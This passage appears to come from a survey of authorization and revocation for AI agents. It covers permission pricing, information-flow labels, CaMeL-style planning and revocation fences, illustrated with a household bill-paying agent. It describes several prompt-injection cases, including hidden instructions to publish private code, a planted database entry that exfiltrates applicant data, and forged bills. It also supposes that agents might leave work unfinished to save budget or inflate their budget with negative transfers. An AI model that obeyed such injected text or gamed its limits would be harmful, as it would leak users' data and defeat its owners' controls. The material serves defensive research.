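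The permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of RoBERTa-large's needless grants. Noyan attributes this to the permission being too broad, since it covers both harmless and sensitive data, and thinks splitting it would help more than a better classifier.

All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the evaluation doesn't show what happens when an attacker alters a task description. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much in that case. Noyan also argues that the classifier doesn't need to improve as AI agents improve, because it judges only the task description. That seems right for short errands, but it is much harder to predict the permissions a week's work will require from a one-line description.

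### Showing the AI agent what permissions cost

A permission check usually happens after an AI agent has chosen its next step. Parkinson and colleagues want the agent to see beforehand what each option would cost in permissions. Under their proposal of October 2026, elastic least privilege, an AI agent always holds a small baseline. It can acquire more for short periods, within an outer limit that its owner sets, and pays for the extra permissions from a budget:

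```
cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)     over the extra permissions held
```

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the AI agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as handling untrusted text, seeing private data and being able to publish. The multiplier is 1.5 if the agent has one of these three and 3 if it has two. The agent cannot get the third, however much budget it has left. The budget refills slowly, and if it runs out, the agent drops back to its baseline.

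Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea of pricing access to a 2004 report by the JASON group for the American intelligence community. The report proposed risk tokens for access to documents. The designers of a later scheme worried that budget decisions would burden its users, but an AI agent can compare prices at every step without tiring. The household's agent might see that reminding the householder about a low balance is free, while permission to sell her shares is expensive.

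In the proposal's main example, an AI agent has to repair a public software project. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units per minute, then adds write access for another six minutes at a combined 14 units per minute, and gives up both permissions when it finishes. This uses 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

In another example, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The budget runs out after the agent has gained access to eight private projects, and the ban on the forbidden combination blocks publication. The ban matters more here because eight projects could be enough for a thief.

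These figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the idea on a language model, so nobody knows whether visible prices would change what AI agents do. The agents might ignore the prices, or save their budget by leaving work unfinished. The proposed experiment would compare AI agents that see no prices, receive a written instruction to prefer fewer permissions, see prices but have no binding budget, or see prices and have a binding budget.

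### Permissions that grow and shrink

A householder might let a new AI agent pay up to $100 at a time, then raise the cap to $400 after three months without a mistake. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) accepts such gradual increases within a limit fixed by the user, but objects to schemes in which good performance raises the limit itself. If the householder's fixed limit rules out borrowing, good performance could raise the agent's payment cap to $400 but could never give it permission to borrow.

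A record of correct payments is evidence that the AI agent is reliable. It is weaker evidence of security, because an agent under an attacker's control could build the same record and then exploit it. The paper therefore requires outside evidence for security claims, such as an independent audit or a test that the agent can't run on itself.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) reduces the decision to a score, which sets one of six levels of authority:

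```
score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk
```

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. With these weights, an AI agent with perfect trust and stability scores 0.6 even at maximum risk, while one with trust and stability of 0.6 scores only 0.48 at zero risk. A good record can outweigh a present danger, so there is a strong reason to keep a separate ceiling. The policy has run only in simulation, where the six levels had no permissions attached.

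Evidence can also go out of date. Tomašev and colleagues want access rights to last only while an AI agent continues to meet the required measures of trust. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) develops this idea further. In Shajari's scheme, evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to present conditions. The evidence supports claims about the AI agent, and a policy turns these claims into permissions, up to a limit the principal sets.

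Suppose tests in calm markets have shown that an AI agent can trade safely. If prices then swing violently, the tests are still valid for calm markets but don't cover the new conditions. The AI agent might have to trade in smaller amounts, seek approval or only make recommendations, even though neither its software nor the policy has changed. New evidence can restore its permissions, up to the ceiling. Similarly, the household's AI agent could lose the right to pay without approval when its maker replaces the underlying model, and regain it once the new model passes the same tests.

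Shajari also numbers each change in permissions. An order approved under number 41 but still waiting when number 42 takes effect needs fresh approval. In scripted tests with a simulated broker, the software narrowed and restored permissions and rejected outdated orders. The tests covered only trading, and someone must still specify which evidence depends on which conditions.

### When a model writes the policy

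Ordinary code enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one, so if a model writes the policy, its errors become permissions. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's sample policy for answering urgent work emails, the stated reason limits recipients to people on the user's list, but the rule itself accepts any address at the company. Their design relies on experts, possibly automated ones, to notice such mismatches.

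Designers can restrict the drafting model to trusted inputs, which stops an attacker from dictating the policy. But in the CapScope trials, the shared task policy also came from trusted inputs, and 33 of 75 attacks still succeeded because they used something the policy allowed for another part of the task. Trusted inputs don't prevent mistakes either. Noyan's task descriptions contained no attacks, yet RoBERTa-large granted unneeded permissions in 23% of the test tasks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that an AI agent under an attacker's influence could predict Conseca's policy and combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful result.

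A ceiling set by a person limits the harm a drafting error can do. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system in which the program hosting an AI agent can set a ceiling for the task, and every later version must keep or narrow it. CapScope's ceiling offers less protection because a model proposes it, and all three successful attacks on CapScope stayed within that ceiling. Ceilings set by people can also be too loose, as Noyan's department ceilings removed little more than a quarter of the risk weight. A householder can set a much tighter one, such as the separate $2,000 account, which caps her loss whatever the policy allows.

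Progent requires approval to widen a policy but not to narrow it, so later errors can't add permissions unnoticed. Its low attack rates are encouraging, but the rule can't correct a first policy that was too broad, and it leaves the hardest decisions to whoever approves additions. People may make these decisions badly, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did, although Progent should require approval much less often. The householder could avoid the problem by setting Progent to reject every addition, but that would also block the landlord's genuine new account.

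## Access to information and the right to use it

Suppose the household's AI agent has to check the householder's partner's hospital bill before paying it. The bill is a scanned image, so the agent uploads it to an online service that turns scans into text. The householder had let the agent read the bill, but nobody had agreed to share the partner's medical details with another company. Yet no permission check failed. The computer correctly let the agent open the file, and the service accepted what looked like an ordinary upload from a customer.

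Zhou and Zhang argue that each such step needs its own decision. In their example, an assistant that writes a report from approved records needs separate permission to read the records, disclose them to a hosted service if it uses one, share the draft with a reviewer and send out the finished report. Permission to read does not settle whether the agent may keep a copy or use the contents for another purpose. The household's agent might save the hospital bill in its notes and bring it up months later, when the householder asks for help choosing insurance.

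Access control checks requests for a file, so it normally stops once the file has been read. An agent that already has the contents has no reason to make another request.

### Checks that continue during use

An entry in an access matrix lets its holder repeat an operation until someone removes the entry. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, propose a broader approach called usage control. It decides whether a right exists each time someone tries to use it, and can keep checking while the use goes on. The decision depends on three kinds of requirement:

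| Requirement | Example of a check before use | Example of a check during use |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization: a rule about the user and the thing used | the AI agent has payments left | nobody has canceled the grant |
| Obligation: something that somebody must do | the householder has accepted the bank's terms | the AI agent keeps a log of what it reads |
| Condition: a fact about the surroundings | it is a business day | the bank's systems are not under attack |

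Use can also change the facts that these checks rely on, so a principal can grant a right that runs out. A householder who wants to allow three payments could have the bank follow this rule:

```
remaining = 3

when the AI agent asks to pay a bill:
    if remaining < 1: refuse
    remaining = remaining - 1
    pay the bill
```

The bank refuses a fourth payment although nobody has revoked anything. Park and Sandhu use the same pattern for prepaid digital content, where each use deducts its price from the customer's credit.

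Counting gets harder when several AI agents share a right. If one payment is left and two agents request it at the same moment, both could pass the check before either reduces the count. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the check and the reduction to happen as one indivisible step. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building AI agents, an agent that hands work to another must give up part of its own budget, so the two can't spend the same allowance. An early version let an agent enlarge its own budget by giving another agent a negative amount. *Specifying a Usage Control System* warns more generally that continuous checks, obligations and simultaneous use make it much harder to state exactly what a policy should do.

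The bank can count payments because they all go through its server. It is much harder to control what happens to a hospital bill after the agent has opened it. Park and Sandhu's approach would need a trusted program wherever the data ends up, like a music player that enforces limits on the songs it plays. For an AI agent, that program would have to sit between the model and its tools and detect which outgoing messages contain information from the bill.

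### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and copies them to anything a program derives from that data. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, a system developed at Microsoft, use a confidentiality label that lists who may read something. When a program combines two sources, only people on both lists may read the result:

```
tax return:      {householder, partner, accountant}
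hospital bill:   {householder, partner, hospital}
summary of both: {householder, partner}
```

If the AI agent tries to email the summary to the accountant, the software blocks the message because the accountant is not allowed to read the hospital bill.

An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and any mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Under the integrity rule, an AI agent may take a protected action only if everything that influenced its decision is trusted. Under the confidentiality rule, the agent may send data only to permitted readers. The confidentiality rule would have stopped the upload of the hospital bill, because the text service was not a permitted reader.

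The integrity rule, applied strictly, would block every bill payment, because the amount comes from outside the household. A workable policy would apply the rule to the payee but not to the amount.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines labels with two separate language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, trace the separation to a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. If the householder asks for her latest electricity bill to be paid, the plan might look like this:

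```
bill   = read_latest_bill("electricity company")
amount = ask_reader("How much is due?", bill)
pay("electricity company", amount)
```

1. A planning model receives the householder's request and a description of the tools, and writes the plan. It never sees the bill.
2. An interpreter, a conventional program that carries out the plan line by line, fetches the bill. It records where the bill came from and who may read it.
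3. A second model reads the bill and returns the amount. This model has no tools, so a command hidden in the bill can't make it send or pay anything.
4. The interpreter stores the answer as `amount`, with labels for its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before calling `pay`, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that looks at the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

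Separating the models stops a forged bill from adding a step to the plan, but the bill can still supply a bad value. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample plan that looks up Bob's address in a channel's messages and then sends him "Meeting at 3pm". Someone who posts a false address in the channel can redirect the message without changing the plan. The labels mark the address as coming from untrusted messages, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient will block the call.

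### What CaMeL costs, and what came after it

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests support the security claim but not the claim about task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that the policy checks accounted for much of the reduction in task completion. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL completed 37.5% of runs with the checks on, about half its rate with them off. Both teams were presenting their own systems, but a third comparison, in *Kairos* (2026), also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks.

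Newer systems sacrifice much less usefulness for security. Randori, an AI agent that Garby and colleagues built, completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. With Qwen3.6-35B, Kairos completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks, against 87.0% for an undefended agent. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%. But when those tasks included an attack, it completed only 37.1%, against 55.5% without a defense, because it holds back some actions that later steps depend on.

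CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Suppose payments above $500 need the householder's approval, and a plan calls for twenty minutes of sorting bills, then a $600 payment without approval. CaMeL would block the payment only when the plan reached that step. CaMeLoT can reject the plan at the start and show the planning model which path broke the rule, so it can add the missing approval step.

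CaMeL's protection can also fail when one AI agent instructs another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, applied CaMeL to each of three agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A planted database entry contained an instruction to also send the data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent treated the entry as data, but pasted the summary containing it into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole text as a trusted request and added the email to its plan.

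Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so the benchmark may be too easy for recent models. On another benchmark of professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Separate channels lowered those two models' success by less than one further point. This kind of protection therefore seems to reduce task success less when models are better at planning.

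### Harmless permissions that add up to a leak

An AI agent that handles a household's paperwork has good reasons to read private files, read messages from strangers and send email. Together, these permissions let a stranger obtain the household's tax return, as in the earlier example of the fake electricity bill, even though the agent is authorized to make each request.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests Noyan's suggestion of blocking a risky pair of permissions only when the AI agent tries to use both. A program outside the model sorts actions into types, such as reading, writing and sending outside the organization, and records which types the agent has used in the session. It refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. If reading and sending outside are such a pair, the agent may read the tax return and discuss it with the householder, but the program will block any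 later email to a stranger. The program can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a file, writing its contents somewhere else and then sending them to a colleague.

Muruaga proves that, under certain assumptions, no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. Suppose a leak requires both reading and sending, and the list forbids that pair. Once either action is in the history, the program refuses the other.

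The proof assumes that every forbidden outcome needs at least two types of action and that the list contains a necessary pair for each. The program must also handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, one AI agent could read while another sends, and both could pass the check before the program recorded either action. The list must also stay fixed during the session. A restriction can be lifted before the session starts if the task requires it, for example if the householder wants her tax return emailed to an accountant, but the pair then gives no protection for that session.

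Muruaga tested the system without relying on a model's resistance by inserting the attacker's chosen action after the AI agent's first legitimate step. In four groups of AgentDojo tasks, the rate of successful leaks fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of them through. The system also let through 60.4% of attacks that did direct harm, since a single permitted action was enough for those. The share of tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 when nobody could.

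An attacker can also get around the history by having the agent read data in one session and send it in the next. This gap, which Muruaga acknowledges, matters for a household agent that keeps notes, because a tax return it summarized on Monday may still be in those notes on Tuesday.

### When everything becomes restricted

A rule based on history also blocks harmless messages. After reading the tax return, the agent couldn't email the landlord to say that the rent will arrive on Friday. Labels should be more precise, but anything a language model has read may influence anything it writes. Cautious software therefore has to give each output the labels of the whole conversation. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) observes that these labels can quickly become too restrictive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in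 which every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

One remedy is to hide restricted data from the planning model, as CaMeL does by storing the amount of a bill in a variable. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that hiding data this way reduces needless labeling without weakening the guarantee, though it slows the agent down. Flowsh, which protects agents that run commands on a computer, adds labels only from the files and websites a command actually uses.

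Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh made 5.8 times fewer requests per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it made 22.5 times fewer requests and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. The lower completion rates seem worth accepting for fewer requests, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved after a long run of requests.

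*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests graded labels, which would estimate how much an output reveals about each source. These would be risky for important decisions, because a tiny amount of information can matter a great deal. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a source may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The answer contains almost no information, yet it decides whether confidential data leaves the organization. The same paper's proposal to relax labels for material with a verified signature is safer, provided the signer has authority over the decision.

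### Who may lift a restriction

Even precise labels will block some things the householder wants, so somebody has to be able to relax them. Zhou and Zhang distinguish declassification, which releases restricted data, from endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. Leaving either decision to the model requesting to send the data is risky, because an attacker may be directing it. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model's explanation can serve as evidence but can't remove a label.

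Flowsh leaves these decisions to the user. It holds back changes to files until she decides, and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave the computer. When it requests approval, it shows her what might leak, which is more useful than showing her a command and asking whether to run it. But she isn't always the right person to ask. She can approve the release of her own tax return, but releasing the hospital bill should also require her partner's consent.

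Randori's planning model writes endorsements into the plan earlier, before the AI agent reads anything untrusted, so hidden instructions can't add one. Garby and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof that an endorsement which lets untrusted data influence an action doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

Endorsement allowed both successful attacks on Randori. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but couldn't do the user's task either. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL and other systems have failed on similar cases. Labels can identify a file as the source of a payment request but can't establish whether the request is honest, so the householder still needs a fixed list of payees and a cap on amounts.

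### Text that a model has rewritten

A summary may share no sentence with its sources, so software can't track restricted information by searching for copied words. The software can instead give the whole summary the labels of everything the model read, which is safe but brings back the problem of spreading labels. Approvals are harder to preserve. Zhou and Zhang say that permission to send a report to one person should still be limited to that person after a model summarizes it, though "approved for Alice" could easily become "approved". They suggest linking each claim in a summary to the original statement and to the decisions its source may influence. Keeping those links when a model merges several sources is still an open problem.

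Programs can lose track of information too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could miss a leak of this kind:

```
rich = true
low  = true
if balance > 50000:  low = false
if low:              rich = false
if rich:             email a stranger "rich"
```

When the balance is high, the program sets `low` to false, and CaMeL labels `low` as secret. The program then skips the line that would have changed `rich`. CaMeL labels only the variables that a program actually changes, so `rich` stays public and the email goes out, revealing that the balance is above $50,000. Garby and colleagues' interpreter prevents this leak. They proved that if the plan relaxes no labels, secrets can affect what an outsider observes only through whether the program finishes.

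Such proofs cover only the software that enforces the labels. Flowsh stores the labels with files, so they remain in later sessions on the same computer. But if the householder lets her AI agent email the tax return to an accountant, the accountant's mail program will probably ignore the label. She then has to rely on the accountant's duty of confidentiality.

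## Withdrawing authority from an agent at work

A householder's decision to stop her AI agent may not reach the helpers it has hired. The agent may also have scheduled payments and told the electricity company that it acts for her. Property and agency law have long had to decide what happens to such arrangements when the authority behind them ends.

### How rights end in law

An owner can usually end a license at will, whereas a lease normally runs its full term, which protects a tenant who has made plans that depend on the house. An AI agent has no such plans to protect, but other people may have relied on the agent, and agency law covers them more carefully than property law does.

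Suppose she writes to dismiss her human assistant, and he pays the gas bill before the letter arrives. Under the American Law Institute's test of reasonable belief, he still had actual authority to pay it. That authority ends once he reads the letter, but the electricity company may still think he acts for her. The official comment in the Colorado Code (2021) repeats the Restatement's rule that apparent authority doesn't end just because actual authority has. If he agrees to another payment plan with the company, she may owe the money, so she has to tell the company as well as him.

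Stopping an AI agent is easier in one respect, because the bank can refuse its requests whether or not the agent has been told that its authority has ended. But refusing those requests doesn't inform a payee who still believes the agent acts for the principal.

### Death, incapacity and silence

Under the Virginia Code, a power of attorney ends when the principal becomes incapacitated, unless it is durable. A durable power survives her incapacity or begins with it, so her assistant can keep paying the bills when she most needs him to. NCCUSL credits an earlier uniform act with introducing durable powers. The same act also validated what a legal agent does in good faith after the principal's death, as long as he doesn't know she has died.

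Third parties get similar protection. Under the Utah Code, people who act in good faith under a power of attorney, without actual knowledge that it has ended, can bind the principal and her heirs. Colorado's comment extends this to a bank that doesn't know of the principal's death, even if the legal agent does. California's Probate Code section 4305 lets the legal agent sign a sworn statement that he knew of no termination. Anyone who relies on the statement in good faith can treat it as conclusive proof that the power was still in force.

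An AI agent can't swear to anything, and it is hard to say what it knows. For example, it might open a funeral director's invoice without concluding that the householder has died. A bank's server doesn't have to establish what the agent knows if it checks before each payment that the agent still has authority. A landlord usually has no record of the agent's authority to check, so he has a better case for protection if he relies on authority that has ended.

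The Utah Code also provides that a legal agent's authority doesn't lapse merely because time has passed. That suits a son who manages his mother's money, since he owes her fiduciary duties and will notice if she dies. An AI agent might keep paying for her magazine subscriptions for years after her death, so its authority should lapse unless somebody renews it.

But if the grant lapses while the householder is in the hospital for three months, her rent could go unpaid. She could name someone else who may renew it, ideally the person who holds her durable power of attorney. The grant could also narrow before it ends, so that for, say, ninety days after a missed renewal, the AI agent could pay only the rent and utilities, at their usual amounts.

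### A switch in front of the account

The simplest technical means of revocation is a revocable forwarder, a small program that passes requests on until its owner switches it off:

```
function makeRevocable(target):
    enabled = true

    function balance():
        if not enabled: refuse
        return target.balance()

    function pay(payee, amount):
        if not enabled: refuse
        target.pay(payee, amount)

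    function revoke():
        enabled = false

    return { for_agent: { balance, pay }, for_owner: { revoke } }
```

The householder calls `makeRevocable` with the capped bill payer described earlier, gives the AI agent the functions in `for_agent`, and keeps `revoke`. In the mailing-list discussion that Karp started, the capability researcher Mark Miller calls this "temporal attenuation", because the holder has the full authority until the grantor shuts it off.

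If the AI agent has shared these functions with helpers, the helpers lose access at the same moment. Cutting off only one helper requires giving each its own forwarder. Miller prefers interfaces that let users choose, though he concedes that cutting off everyone downstream is arguably more intuitive.

The forwarder takes some programming effort. Chris Hibbert, another participant, had worked on several capability systems in which narrowing a permission was trivial but making it revocable took extra work, because someone had to build and manage a second set of functions for the owner. Every request also passes through one more program, which has to be running. A payment that has already passed the `enabled` check when the householder calls `revoke` will still go through.

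### Authority that runs out

The householder has to remember to use a forwarder, and her command has to get through. Bucci and colleagues accept that a broken network connection can prevent revocation. An expiry time works even when the connection is broken. In computing, a lease is a permission with a short fixed term that its holder must keep renewing. If the householder or the server that renews it disappears, the lease runs out without any further message.

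The shorter the term, the less an AI agent can do after she revokes its authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest budgeting for the requests that may still get through:

```
late requests = v × (T + d)
```

Here v is the rate of requests, T is the lifetime of the token and d is the time that news of the revocation takes to arrive. Suppose an AI agent makes two requests a minute and the news takes one minute. The agent could make 2 × (10 + 1) = 22 late requests with a ten-minute token and 2,882 with a 24-hour token.

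The ten-minute token needs 144 renewals a day, and a fault in the renewal service would stop legitimate work. That is a real drawback for an agent that works around the clock, but a bill-paying agent can request a fresh token only on the few days when it has something to pay. Bucci and colleagues point out that expiry also saves storage, because a service can delete its record of a revoked grant once the grant would have expired anyway. They think the service that allows the delegation should ideally choose how long the grant lasts.

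### When a revocation gets lost

OAuth lets an application ask the authorization server, with one request, to invalidate a token before it expires. However, services that have stored an earlier approval may keep accepting the token until they receive notice of the revocation. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when some services never receive that notice.

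The researchers' system sent each revocation to two receivers. Each receiver was responsible for four gateways, the programs that check an AI agent's requests before they reach its tools. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the message, but the researchers blocked one from passing it on. Its gateways then let through 112 of 225 calls, and all 112 took effect. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions on each of two sets of machines.

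The proportion, almost exactly half, follows from the design and doesn't indicate how often revocations get lost in practice. More worryingly, the sender received the same acknowledgements as when every gateway applied the revocation. In another test, a live AI agent chose its own calls. When revocation worked, the gateways denied all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. When part of the message was lost, they allowed 344 calls, which caused 145 changes to files or databases.

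A bank's app should therefore display "revoked" only after every gateway has confirmed the change and nobody has observed a late effect. This takes longer, and a single unreachable gateway can leave the householder unsure whether the revocation worked.

### Sparing a helper with another valid grant

Suppose the householder's AI agent and her partner's AI agent have both hired the same bill checker, which uses a payment agent at another company. If the householder withdraws her authority, a system that cancels the bill checker and every agent below it would also stop work on her partner's bills. In a simpler chain, a system that works only within one company might cancel too little, cutting off a bill checker but leaving the payment agent it hired elsewhere active.

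VERA treats each grant as an arrow in a graph and calculates who has lost their last source of authority:

```
parties to cut off = reach(G) − reach(G without the withdrawn grant)
```

In this formula, reach(G) contains every party connected to a principal by an unbroken chain of valid grants. The bill checker still has a chain from the partner, so nobody loses authority. If the partner withdraws as well, the bill checker and the payment agent both lose their authority.

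When several grants are withdrawn at once, the software has to remove all of them before calculating who loses authority. Suppose either of two grants is enough to keep a party's authority, and both are withdrawn. If the software checks each withdrawal separately, it will treat the other grant as intact both times and cut off nobody. In random graphs, Liu, Yu and Jiang found that combining the separate results missed at least one party who should have been cut off in about 21% of the sampled groups of withdrawals.

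The researchers also ran 500 tests on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for AI agents. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another valid grant. VERA preserved the agent's authority every time, while canceling everything below the withdrawn grant removed that authority every time. The researchers designed the workflows, so the tests don't show how common shared agents are.

For a graph of 2,000 parties, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signed evidence took 464 milliseconds. Both delays are small, since they occur once per revocation rather than at every request. Cooperation is a greater burden, because each company must sign a record of all the grants its agents have accepted and disclose part of the graph to whoever checks the result. VERA also assumes that any one grant is enough. A payment that needs approval from both partners should stop if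 either approval is lost, which requires a different formula.

### Stopping work already under way

Withdrawing a permission may not stop a task that has already used it, and a command to cancel the task may not stop it either. *Airlock (2026)* compares what common agent software offers for stopping tasks. A2A doesn't guarantee that a request to cancel a task will succeed, and it has no command for canceling all tasks at once. Under MCP, the recipient of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

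*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks with small programs that needed no language model. In every framework, at least one way of running a tool let the tool's action take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. In several, actions also took effect after a reported timeout. The tests show that this failure can happen but don't measure how often it does. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. The gate blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change.

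The same problem arises in the services that AI agents use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, studied Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs. Even after every server had applied a revocation, a request that had passed its check earlier could still write its data. Blocking new requests therefore doesn't prevent old ones from having unwanted effects. Santos-Grueiro's fix blocks new requests and waits for the old ones to finish before reporting that the revocation is complete. The householder would have to wait for that confirmation, but unrelated requests could continue.

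### Closing every path from one grant

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, combine these ideas for tasks that spread across several companies. Their paper, from September 2026, begins with a case in which three sensible precautions fail. In the household, it might go like this:

1. On Tuesday, the AI agent asks a payment firm to reserve $118 for the electricity bill. It also puts a message in the firm's queue asking it to complete the payment on Friday.
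2. On Wednesday, the householder cancels the task, and the firm's software acknowledges this.
3. She revokes the AI agent's token.
4. She shuts down the AI agent and sees that its process has ended.
5. On Friday, a worker program at the firm picks up the message and makes the payment.

The worker doesn't need the token, because the queue accepted the message while the token was valid. Shutting down the worker would stop this payment, but the worker also handles payments for her partner under a separate grant. If the firm does nothing, her canceled payment could go through on her partner's authority.

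Zhu and Wang call their goal root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant from which the other permissions came. Quiescence means that no registered service will accept any new action that relies on that grant, and that every relevant action a service accepted before it stopped accepting such actions is recorded. Work under other grants can continue.

The process begins with a cut, a permanent entry in a central ledger that retires the current version of the grant. From then on, nobody can use that version to issue or widen permissions. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and of messages still in transit. The cut doesn't stop the queued payment, since the payment firm may not have received notice of it yet.

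Each service then installs a fence at the last point where it can still refuse an action. The payment firm records the fence as an entry in its own ordered log. It rejects any action after that entry that relies on the old grant, and issues a receipt for each such action it accepted before the fence. Because the log sets the order, the companies don't need to compare clocks. If the fence is in place by Thursday, the firm will refuse to turn the reservation into a payment on Friday.

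Messages between companies must be handled separately, because a message can still be in transit when one company truthfully reports that it has sent everything and another that it has received nothing. Each message therefore has a unique number, and the system must confirm that the recipient accepted it into a known task, that a fence rejected it, or that it expired.

Work that the partner has independently authorized can continue only after the system switches it to the partner's current grant in a single step. The switch can't change the operation or widen its possible effects. Work that needed both partners' authority from the start can't continue this way, because there is no independent grant to switch to.

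A separate program checks the evidence and returns one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every registered service has a fence, and the system has accounted for all the old work and messages.
- **Not quiescent:** there is evidence of a specific problem, such as an open task or an action accepted after the fence.
- **Indeterminate:** evidence is missing or contradictory, so nobody can tell whether the old grant could still cause an action.

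Neither of the last two verdicts ever changes to the first just because time has passed. This rule is sensible because silence from a payment firm could mean either that it has finished or that its connection is down.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 cases on a local ledger, using a worker that kept going after it acknowledged a cancellation. The worker's late action went through in both cases that used cancellation alone, and it also went through with the cut alone. With a cut and a fence, the system rejected the same action in both cases. The fence still worked after a restart and against a process that had opened the ledger before the cut.

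All 17 cases gave the outcome that Zhu and Wang had specified beforehand, and a separately written checker confirmed the results. They then altered the records in 44 ways, recalculating the digital fingerprints so that the changes wouldn't be obvious, and the checker rejected all 44. This is good evidence that the software follows its design, and the comparison shows that the fence is what stops late actions. But they chose the cases themselves, the actions were harmless ledger entries, and the tests didn't involve any outside service.

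They also prove that a "quiescent" verdict is correct under stated assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that the list of registered services covers every path by which the old grant could cause an action. If the AI agent opened an account with an unregistered service, the verdict wouldn't cover it. A registered company that offers no way to inspect or block its pending work would leave the verdict indeterminate, perhaps forever. Such a list seems manageable for a household that uses one bank and one payment firm, but it would be very hard to complete for an AI agent that browses freely and signs up for services.

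Quiescence also does not undo actions already taken. If the firm had paid the bill before installing its fence, the payment would stand, and the householder would have to ask for a refund.

### Reliance and unfinished work

Letting earlier payments stand limits the householder's control but protects the people she deals with. If she could cancel last week's rent by revoking her AI agent's authority today, her landlord could never be sure he had been paid. Agency law makes a similar compromise by protecting people who acted before they knew that a legal agent's authority had ended. A fence also records when a service received notice of the revocation, whereas it is often hard to prove when a person learned of one.

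The landlord may have no fence to block the AI agent's instructions after the householder withdraws its authority, though. If the agent has been arranging repairs with him, he may keep accepting its instructions until she tells him to stop. An expiry date, like other limits on a grant of authority, protects her better if he can see it. Even California's rule about sworn statements does not override the expiry terms in a power of attorney.

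Stopping the agent suddenly can also leave the household worse off than either finishing the task or never starting it. Suppose the agent is changing electricity suppliers and has ended the old contract but not yet signed the new one. Whoever takes over must find out which steps took effect. Zhou and Zhang warn that retrying an operation with an unknown outcome may repeat it. In this case, the household could pay two deposits.

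Zhu and Wang treat repairing such a situation as a separate task that needs its own authority. They cite work from 1987 on "sagas", long transactions that an application can reverse through explicit compensating steps. The original grant could name those steps and someone who may carry them out. For the change of supplier, the householder's partner might be allowed to reinstate the old contract and recover a deposit, but not to sign anything new.

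The householder could then stop the agent in one of two ways. If she is only replacing a reliable agent, she can let it finish what it has begun and start nothing else. If she suspects that someone has taken control of it, she should stop it at once and let her partner clean up. Stopping it at once is the better default, because she may not know which situation she is in, and it is usually easier to repair a broken supplier contract than to recover a payment from a thief.

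## Records and responsibility

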